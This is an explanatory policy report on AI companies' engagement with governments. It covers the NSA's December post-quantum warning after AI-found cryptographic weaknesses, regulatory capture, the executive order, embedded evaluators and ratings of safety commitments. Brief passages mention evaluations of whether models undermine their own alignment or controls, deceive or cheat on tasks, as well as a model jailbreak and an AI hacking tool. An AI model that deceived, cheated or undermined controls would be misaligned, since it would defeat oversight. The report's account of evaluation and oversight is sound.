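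Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told Fortune that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure (Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*).

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, and said that these and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". In a second statement that day, issued jointly with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because networks that take years to change need an early start even if nobody can attack them yet. But someone who read only the first statement would have thought the danger much more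 urgent than someone who read only the second.

Readers also had trouble telling which discovery the officials meant. Otto's report that day linked the NSA's advice to the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin were more careful, noting that the NSA had mentioned several companies and had kept the lattice standards in its guidance. Readers who connected the two stories heard on Monday that the new standards were slightly weaker than people thought, and on Wednesday that everyone should adopt them at once.

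Late that night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly backed the faster move. Prince added that Cloudflare had received a briefing but could not yet share the details, and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised most users to take "a measured approach".

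On Thursday British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said it posed no immediate threat, according to a Register report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The New York Times reported the same day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Experts told Geller there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

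Markets had already reacted. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several methods that cryptocurrencies also use, and bitcoin fell below $52,000 that week (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Cybersecurity shares rose sharply. Within hours of the warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's first year moved 50 coins from each to safer addresses, according to a CoinDesk report quoted by Tsai.

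By Friday the Financial Times had reported, citing two people familiar with the disclosures, that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a version of RSA that protects much online banking. The report was reassuring, but its sources were unnamed, whereas the warning about RSA came from Prince, an executive who had been briefed.

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that finally distinguished the two findings (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the undisclosed weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They also said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The White House promoted the statement alongside one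 from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying that "bank accounts are not being drained".

VandeHei's account of the summer talks came out on Sunday. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and blamed missing details for increasingly dire speculation online. If officials and companies had explained on Wednesday that the warning was not about the lattice papers, as the companies did on Saturday, they could have prevented some of this without helping an attacker.

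### The cases side by side

| Question | Mythos Preview | Undisclosed weaknesses | Lattice result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard first, outside the company? | Senior US officials | The US government, including the NSA and CAISI | Outside cryptographers and the US government |
| Who heard next? | Rival companies, chosen partners and large banks | Cloudflare by 2 December, British officials by 3 December | Everyone |
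| How long before the public? | Unclear because of the leak | Probably weeks or months; the companies withhold the exact dates | 14 days for the cryptographers |
| What did the companies withhold? | The model, except from chosen users | The methods and the names of the affected algorithms | No part of the result, as far as is known |
| Who can make the repair? | The maintainers of each program | Everyone who uses the affected cryptography | Nobody needs to yet |

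Anthropic could warn the whole world about Mythos while keeping the model to itself, because knowing that a strong hacking tool exists does not let anyone use it. A weakness in mathematics is harder to keep secret. A skilled researcher with a strong model might be able to find it from the right hint, and official advice can contain hints. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, quoted by Tsai, concluded from the NSA's guidance that some common elliptic-curve methods were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. His inference is plausible but uncertain, since the NSA did not describe the methods it wanted removed as broken, and none of them is currently approved for the sensitive networks its guidance covered.

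### Telling one government first

Supporters of telling Washington first argue that it gives defenders time. The NSA can check a mathematical claim, work out which systems depend on the affected method and prepare instructions before publication shows attackers, including hostile governments, where to look. VandeHei calls the agency the only one in the federal government with the skill and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

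How much this secrecy is worth depends on two delays. Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, gave a rule for encrypted data. Some data will be exposed if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to install new encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind. If defenders hear about the problem *d* years late, the condition becomes *x* + *d* + *y* > *z*.

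Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for ten years, needs four years to change its systems, and faces an attack in 15 years. It has a year to spare. If officials keep the whole problem secret for two years, the hospital will finish too late to protect some of its records, unless the secrecy also delays the attackers by at least a year. Complete secrecy therefore helps only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders.

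Officials and companies can avoid most of this trade-off by announcing that everyone should upgrade while withholding the method. They did roughly this on 2 December, and it works unusually well here because the replacement standards already exist. It still leaves a problem for organisations that cannot replace everything at once, because without the names of the affected algorithms they don't know what to replace first.

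Allied governments have reason to object, because they use the same cryptography and Anthropic and OpenAI mention reporting only to the US government in their joint statement. Britain knew by 3 December, but the public statements do not show when it found out or which other countries knew. An American company could tell several allies at once, as OpenAI did when it briefed the Five Eyes partners on its cyber model in April. That would increase the risk of a leak, but telling only the US government lets it decide which allies can start their repairs.

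Another objection is that the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that nobody else knows about is useful for spying, and the agency has kept such weaknesses secret before. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and told Microsoft only after losing control of a tool that exploited it. In 2017 attackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. American agencies have a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw, but the government's own officials make the decision.

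The NSA's behaviour in December counts against this suspicion. It told everyone to upgrade, which will make its own spying harder, and it did so sooner than the companies expected. There is still some reason for concern. The New York Times reported that the agency had spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and was guarding the results, according to Faisal. Outsiders cannot check whether it found other weaknesses that it prefers to keep secret.

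The public also needs time, because companies have to find out where they use old encryption, then budget for and buy new equipment. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) argues for faster defence and accountable institutions instead of a permanent monopoly over discovery. The news moved bitcoin and cybersecurity shares, so people who hear early could also profit from it.

The companies' arrangement with the government still lacks a deadline, the part of coordinated disclosure that puts pressure on whoever holds the secret. The joint statement of 5 December sets no date for naming the affected algorithms or publishing the methods. These could have separate deadlines, with the names due within months, so that defenders can set priorities, and the methods much later.

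### Whether to slow the research

The NSA reportedly asked the companies for more than disclosure. According to Faisal, it asked them to stop their cryptography work and confine anything further to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. OpenAI had already set its own limit in mid-November, when its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

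Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies but opposes slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She adds that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses while defenders learned less.

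Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement. They have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The argument is still good, and the two companies' separate discoveries of weaknesses suggest that others could find them too. But it barely covers theft. If American companies are a year ahead of everyone else, stealing their unpublished results may be an adversary's quickest way to catch up, and a pause would at least leave less to steal.

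Better security around the results would deal with theft more directly, and both companies say they have tightened theirs. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The small team the NSA reportedly wanted would reduce the risk further, but it could exclude the independent cryptographers who took only two weeks to assess the lattice result.

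## Independence: whether close engagement lets companies shape their own oversight

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with US officials on what to tell the public about the encryption weaknesses, and no outsider could check their choices. When companies and officials work this closely, critics worry about regulatory capture, where oversight serves the companies more than the public.

### What counts as capture

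Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. An agency has not been captured if it writes a bad rule through its own ignorance, or if it drops a useless test after a company explains why the test is useless.

A developer might want a government review to last 30 days instead of 90. If it shows that the tests need only three weeks, it is supplying expertise. If it says that delays cost money, and officials weigh this against other interests, it is exercising ordinary influence. If officials agree even though 30 days is too short for them to find dangerous flaws, that is capture. From outside, all three can look the same on the day of the decision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that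 capture need not involve corruption.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, in which established firms seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep out newcomers. Later writers also count rules that are too weak as capture. Critics accuse AI companies of seeking both, so a company can face the charge whether it supports or opposes government testing. Stigler's version seems less likely at the frontier, where the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. One of Wei's interviewees said regulatory barriers hardly matter next to "billion-dollar training runs".

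### The argument and its weak points

The case that close engagement leads to capture has four premises:

1. Officials depend on companies for information about frontier models.
2. Companies choose what to show them.
3. Companies gain or lose by the rules that result.
4. Outsiders cannot check what passes between them.

The conclusion is that the rules will tend to favour the companies.

Officials depend on companies for information about a model before its release, but less so afterwards. For example, Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Britain's own testers found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Despite this independent finding, Kahn reports, Washington blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, while OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5 got less scrutiny.

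There is good evidence that companies choose what to disclose. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. The evaluator METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

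Legal reporting duties such as the EU's Model Report limit companies' ability to choose which results they disclose. But American federal law has no equivalent, and a company can still withhold a bad result from a voluntary briefing by calling it "not ready".

Companies have a stake in the rules, but they don't all want the same ones, so rivals can correct one another's accounts. This protection fails where the rivals agree. If every developer prefers light penalties, no competitor will argue for heavier ones. One of Wei's interviewees called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it.

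Some warnings also cost the company money, which makes them more believable. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, but its warning also advertised the model, so officials cannot treat the lost sales as proof that the company was sincere. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating for Astra.

The premise that these exchanges are secret is the hardest to rebut. Congress can demand answers and reporters can find sources, but classified sessions and unpublished agreements leave them little to check.

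Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if officials accept what companies tell them. An official who knows that a source is biased can discount it. In June 2026 officials went further, rejecting Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak and forcing two models off the market. One-sided information consistently sways officials towards the companies, but other pressures can outweigh it.

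### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts raised agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, more often than any other channel of influence. It came up in 15 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy, 10 for influence on academic research and 9 for the management of information.

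Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their main fear was that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. They held these views when no rules on general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to say when a policy goes against the public interest.

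A larger and more critical study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The study found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to frame the debate, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws.

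The total is better evidence of how companies argue than of whether they succeed. An executive who tells a reporter that a rule will slow innovation may be right, and officials may ignore the remark. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

Public consultations leave better records than private briefings. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They tested whether businesses overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture, and found the opposite. In their statistical model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cites nearly ten. Government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations also cited more than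 businesses.

The result is weaker evidence against capture than it may seem. The category covers businesses of every kind, not just frontier developers, and a company may leave the work to its trade association. Associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A company that can demonstrate a model to a senator also has less need to cite sources in a public comment. Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to public comments and note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

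### How the executive order changed between May and June

The drafting of Executive Order 14409, which Mythos had prompted, is the best-documented recent case of industry pressure on American AI oversight. Officials spent weeks negotiating the text and disagreed among themselves. According to a Washington Post story cited by Kahn, the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing models, while the intelligence agencies wanted that role. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for medicines, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly criticized the idea. Officials briefed the leading AI companies on the draft, and Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it.

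On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the event about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. President Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

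David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. But according to a Politico account that Kahn cites, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting could turn into licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. One official said that Sacks "derailed" the order. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop frontier models, reportedly made similar calls.

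Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences from the May draft. The revised order cut the government's early access to a covered model from up to 90 days to up to 30, and it added the Commerce secretary to the consultations. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days of early access.

#### What is known about the cause

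The two texts, the cancelled ceremony and Trump's public explanation are on record. The calls are well reported, though mostly through unnamed sources. The timing and officials' statements suggest that the calls led to the cancellation. But Trump may not have needed much persuading. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that he was not keen on the earlier version either.

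The evidence about the cut to 30 days is weaker. One unnamed source told Axios that Sacks had secured the cut and had also kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. But the framework was already voluntary in the leaked May draft, which ruled out compulsory licensing in the same words as the final order. Sacks may have won that point before May or defended it again in June, or the source may have given him too much credit.

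Accounts differ on who said the order was "just something doomers wanted." Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the remark to an unnamed source explaining Trump's decision, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes it to Sacks.

#### Whether it was capture

Industry probably influenced the outcome, but it is much harder to show that the change harmed the public. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and every review had lasted 90 days, the testers would have been reviewing about six models at any time, compared with about two if reviews had lasted 30 days. A small team might do better work on two, but a subtle flaw takes time to find. The accounts of the negotiations include no evidence about how long a good review takes, so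 90, 30 and 14 days look more like bargaining positions than estimates.

Opinion polls do not settle the question. In a survey of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 per cent favoured government testing before release. Both versions of the order provided for such testing, but only if the developer agreed. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice-President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed nearly the same document. Sacks publicly praised the signed order, stressing its ban on licensing (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)).

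The episode also fits the four premises badly. Anthropic and OpenAI spent part of April briefing officials and supported the order, but in May they lost to people who could telephone the president. Officials' need for technical information had little to do with the outcome. Personal access to a leader is a much older kind of influence than technical briefing, and better government testing would not reduce it.

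### The unpublished framework

The August framework, which sets out how the order works in practice, raises the secrecy problem more directly because the participating companies know its details but the public does not. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that outsiders cannot judge the quality or relevance of the tests and that there is "no visibility" into who is shaping the framework.

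Nolan reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy too. A company building its first very capable model has to guess whether the rules will cover it, while its largest competitors have read them and commented on a draft. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a secret NSA benchmark, combined with a say in who gets early access, would let officials pick winners and losers. Large companies can also dislike the uncertainty. In July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described Washington's AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to Fortune.

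There are good security reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train a model to do well on published test questions, or to score just below a published threshold. Publishing the tests could also expose real weaknesses in government networks, or show a hostile state which attacks American officials fear most.

Those reasons apply to the tests and the threshold but not to the procedure. Without helping an attacker, the government could publish who conducts a review, how long each stage lasts, how it chooses trusted partners and how a company can challenge a decision. It could also list the companies that commented on the draft. Keeping this information private mainly benefits those already involved in the discussions.

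### Evaluators inside the companies

One remedy is to let outsiders see what a company sees. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord that both companies signed later that month also calls for independent evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Outside testers usually got a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on company procedures that a tester who receives only the finished model cannot examine, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

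Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

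OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each group has an agreed scope. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | Staff and duration | What they examine | The company's control over reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
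| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Part of its team, on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

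The OpenAI arrangements are narrower than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that access limited to an agreed scope is not employee-level access. Apollo did obtain the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this as essential because it lets readers tell whether evaluators who reported a clean result had been able to test properly.

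#### The first report and its redactions

METR published the first substantial result on 5 November, a week after finishing the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

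METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

Officials would want to know how METR reached these figures, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

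These terms are better than those METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication (METR (2026)). But deeper access has not yet given the public more evidence. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The October assessment went further into commercially sensitive material, so there was more to redact.

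#### How independent they are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In Gyges's view, an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

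The objection about ties is serious, but such ties are hard to avoid because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them know one another. It also counts in METR's favour that it disclosed Anthropic's removal of most of the key evidence, which a captured evaluator would have had reason to play down. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor answers to a public authority and cannot be dismissed by the bank. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

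Governments could solve part of this problem by receiving the unredacted reports. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that rivals could use the information, but neither CAISI nor the EU AI Office is a rival. Officials would get an account of the company written by someone else, along with the evidence behind it. Every extra copy could leak, and companies might respond by showing evaluators less. To guard against the second risk, a law or contract could set the evaluators' access in advance and require the company to give officials a reason before ending it.

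## Evaluating engagement: promises kept, quality of information and effect on decisions

Judging a company's engagement with governments requires asking three separate questions: whether the company did what it promised, whether it gave officials good information, and whether that information led to a better decision. An independent report on a model, for example, does little good if officials read it and decide as they would have anyway.

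The answers can differ, as the water utility example shows. Suppose the developer has promised to tell the US government within ten days about any model that can attack infrastructure. On 1 March its testers find that a checkpoint can break into a utility. On 7 March it sends CAISI an accurate report with the success rate, the test conditions and the results of rival models. The company marks the report confidential, so CAISI does not forward it to CISA, the agency that advises utilities. CISA learns about the flaw in May, from a utility that has been attacked. The developer has kept its promise and supplied good information, but its report did not help protect that utility.

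A company can also have a large effect on a decision without having promised anything. As far as anyone knows, Amazon was under no obligation to report on Fable 5 in June 2026. Its phone calls helped take two models off the market the next day, which was probably not a good effect.

### Promises: the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, on subjects including testing, information sharing and the protection of model weights. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done to meet them. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently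 scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 for the other companies. These scores do not show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies that signed first, which also scored higher, already worked in ways that fitted the commitments better.

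Some points were easy to get. The commitment on watermarking covers only audio and visual content, so a company that produces neither passed automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Every company also got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing information with governments, while nine got credit for sharing information with other companies. To earn either point, a company had to share something it had not made public. Wang and colleagues did not count selling AI to agencies, testifying to Congress or answering an enforcement investigation. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but that material earned it credit only for public reporting.

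OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point through their 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements are good evidence that the companies had a way to share information with the institute, but not of what they shared. A company that gave testers a model for a month would score the same as one that gave them an afternoon. The promise was also weak, because companies said only that they would "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments. A company could argue that a few meetings about future sharing were enough to keep it.

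### Private briefings and public scores

Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without saying so publicly. It may not be free to disclose what it told a government. A zero on this rubric can therefore mean either that the company shared nothing or that it did not make public what it shared.

Google, for example, got no credit for sharing information with governments. Yet, according to VandeHei, it took part in the private talks about encryption with the NSA and CAISI, which went back to the summer of 2026 and became public only in December. Anyone applying the same rubric in October would have missed the talks.

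This error is probably largest for the most sensitive briefings, because they leave the least public evidence. A company that announces a minor agreement could score higher than one whose staff give the NSA classified briefings every week.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway. For classified briefings, such a report could give the number of meetings and the agencies involved without describing the contents. The agencies could then confirm the numbers.

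### Information: what the framework ratings measure

Researchers working from public documents cannot check whether the results in a private briefing were reliable and properly explained, only whether the company has committed to producing and sharing such results.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published a safety framework after the Seoul summit. The paper came from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks. It rated each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. A framework that combined the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.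 The scores are low partly because those industries have had decades to develop their practices.

To score well on the criterion for sharing information with governments and other companies, a company had to commit firmly to sharing particular information with particular recipients. Anthropic got 90 per cent for promising to notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than a defined security standard, and to tell AI safety institutes about worrying abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, also got 90 per cent, for promising threat intelligence to industry partners and more detailed information to its own government. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

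Vague wording lowered the other scores. Google DeepMind got 50 per cent because it listed the information it would share but described the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities". OpenAI got 10 per cent because it mentioned working with governments without saying what it would tell them.

A company can also replace a firm promise with a vague one when it revises its framework. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the August version it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Firm wording doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promise either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing results.

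The overall score barely reflects engagement with governments. The sharing criterion makes up a third of the transparency category, which is 5 per cent of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so its weight is about 0.4 per cent. If OpenAI rewrote its framework and went from 10 to 90 per cent on this criterion, its overall score would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

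Some of the testing criteria relate more closely to the quality of information. One measures whether a company tries as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. OpenAI scored 90 per cent, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75, and five companies scored zero. Another covers whether a company promises not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, and all twelve companies scored zero. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's reports, though it can still redact them.

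These scores show only that a commitment exists. A company could describe thorough tests in its framework and run poor ones, and Stelling and colleagues had no way to find out.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence included a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

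Eight of the nine companies scored higher on information sharing than overall, led by Anthropic with a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a B−. But only one of the ten indicators in that area concerns reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. Others include publishing the standing instructions a company gives its model, signing the EU Code of Practice and answering the institute's own survey. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a political position that gives officials no information about a model. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot work out how much notifying governments counted.

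The experts' comments on testing are more useful to an official than the grades. The experts found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they assessed. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. An official who hears that a model can assist with a biological weapon needs this comparison to know how much difference the model makes.

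The quality of information also depends on when officials receive it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Officials who relied on that testing might not have learned about a dangerous ability until many of the company's staff had been using the model.

The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

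Such changes make companies harder to score, because a company cannot break a promise it has withdrawn. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, although Anthropic explained its reasons at length. An evaluator who checked each company only against its current text would record no failure. Evaluators would do better to score companies against their original promises and note separately when and why they changed them.

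### Why the ratings disagree

The table compares three measures of information sharing. The White House column shows which companies Wang and colleagues credited with sharing information with governments. The framework column gives Stelling and colleagues' scores for commitments to share information with governments and industry. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's grades for information sharing in general.

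| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Safety framework | Index grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Credit | 90% | B+ |
| OpenAI | Credit | 10% | B− |
| Google DeepMind | No credit (as Google) | 50% | B− |
| Amazon | No credit | 75% | Not graded |
| Meta | No credit | 25% | D+ |
| Microsoft | No credit | 10% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 25% | D |

OpenAI scores well in one column and badly in the next because Wang and colleagues counted its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, whereas Stelling and colleagues read only its framework, which is separate from the agreement. The two scores together suggest that OpenAI tells the government more than its own policy requires. This helps officials now, but they would have little to cite if the company stopped.

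Amazon has the opposite pattern, mainly because it published its framework in February 2025, weeks after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. In the framework, Amazon promises to share threat information with government agencies. Wang and colleagues could not have counted that promise, which in any case does not show that Amazon has shared any information.

The overall rankings differ because the assessments set different standards and count different things. Microsoft scored 73 per cent on the White House commitments, where a modest step often earned a full point, and 18 per cent on its framework, which was held to a far more demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, a gap that means little when the scores depend so heavily on judgement. The Future of Life Institute's index put Google DeepMind well ahead. Meta's framework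 describes its threat scenarios more concretely, but the index also counts things like safety research and past incidents.

### Effect: an experiment with Brazilian mayors

None of these ratings measures whether the information changed a decision. To measure that, researchers need to know what officials would have done without the information. A group of economists found this out in Brazil, on a subject unrelated to AI.

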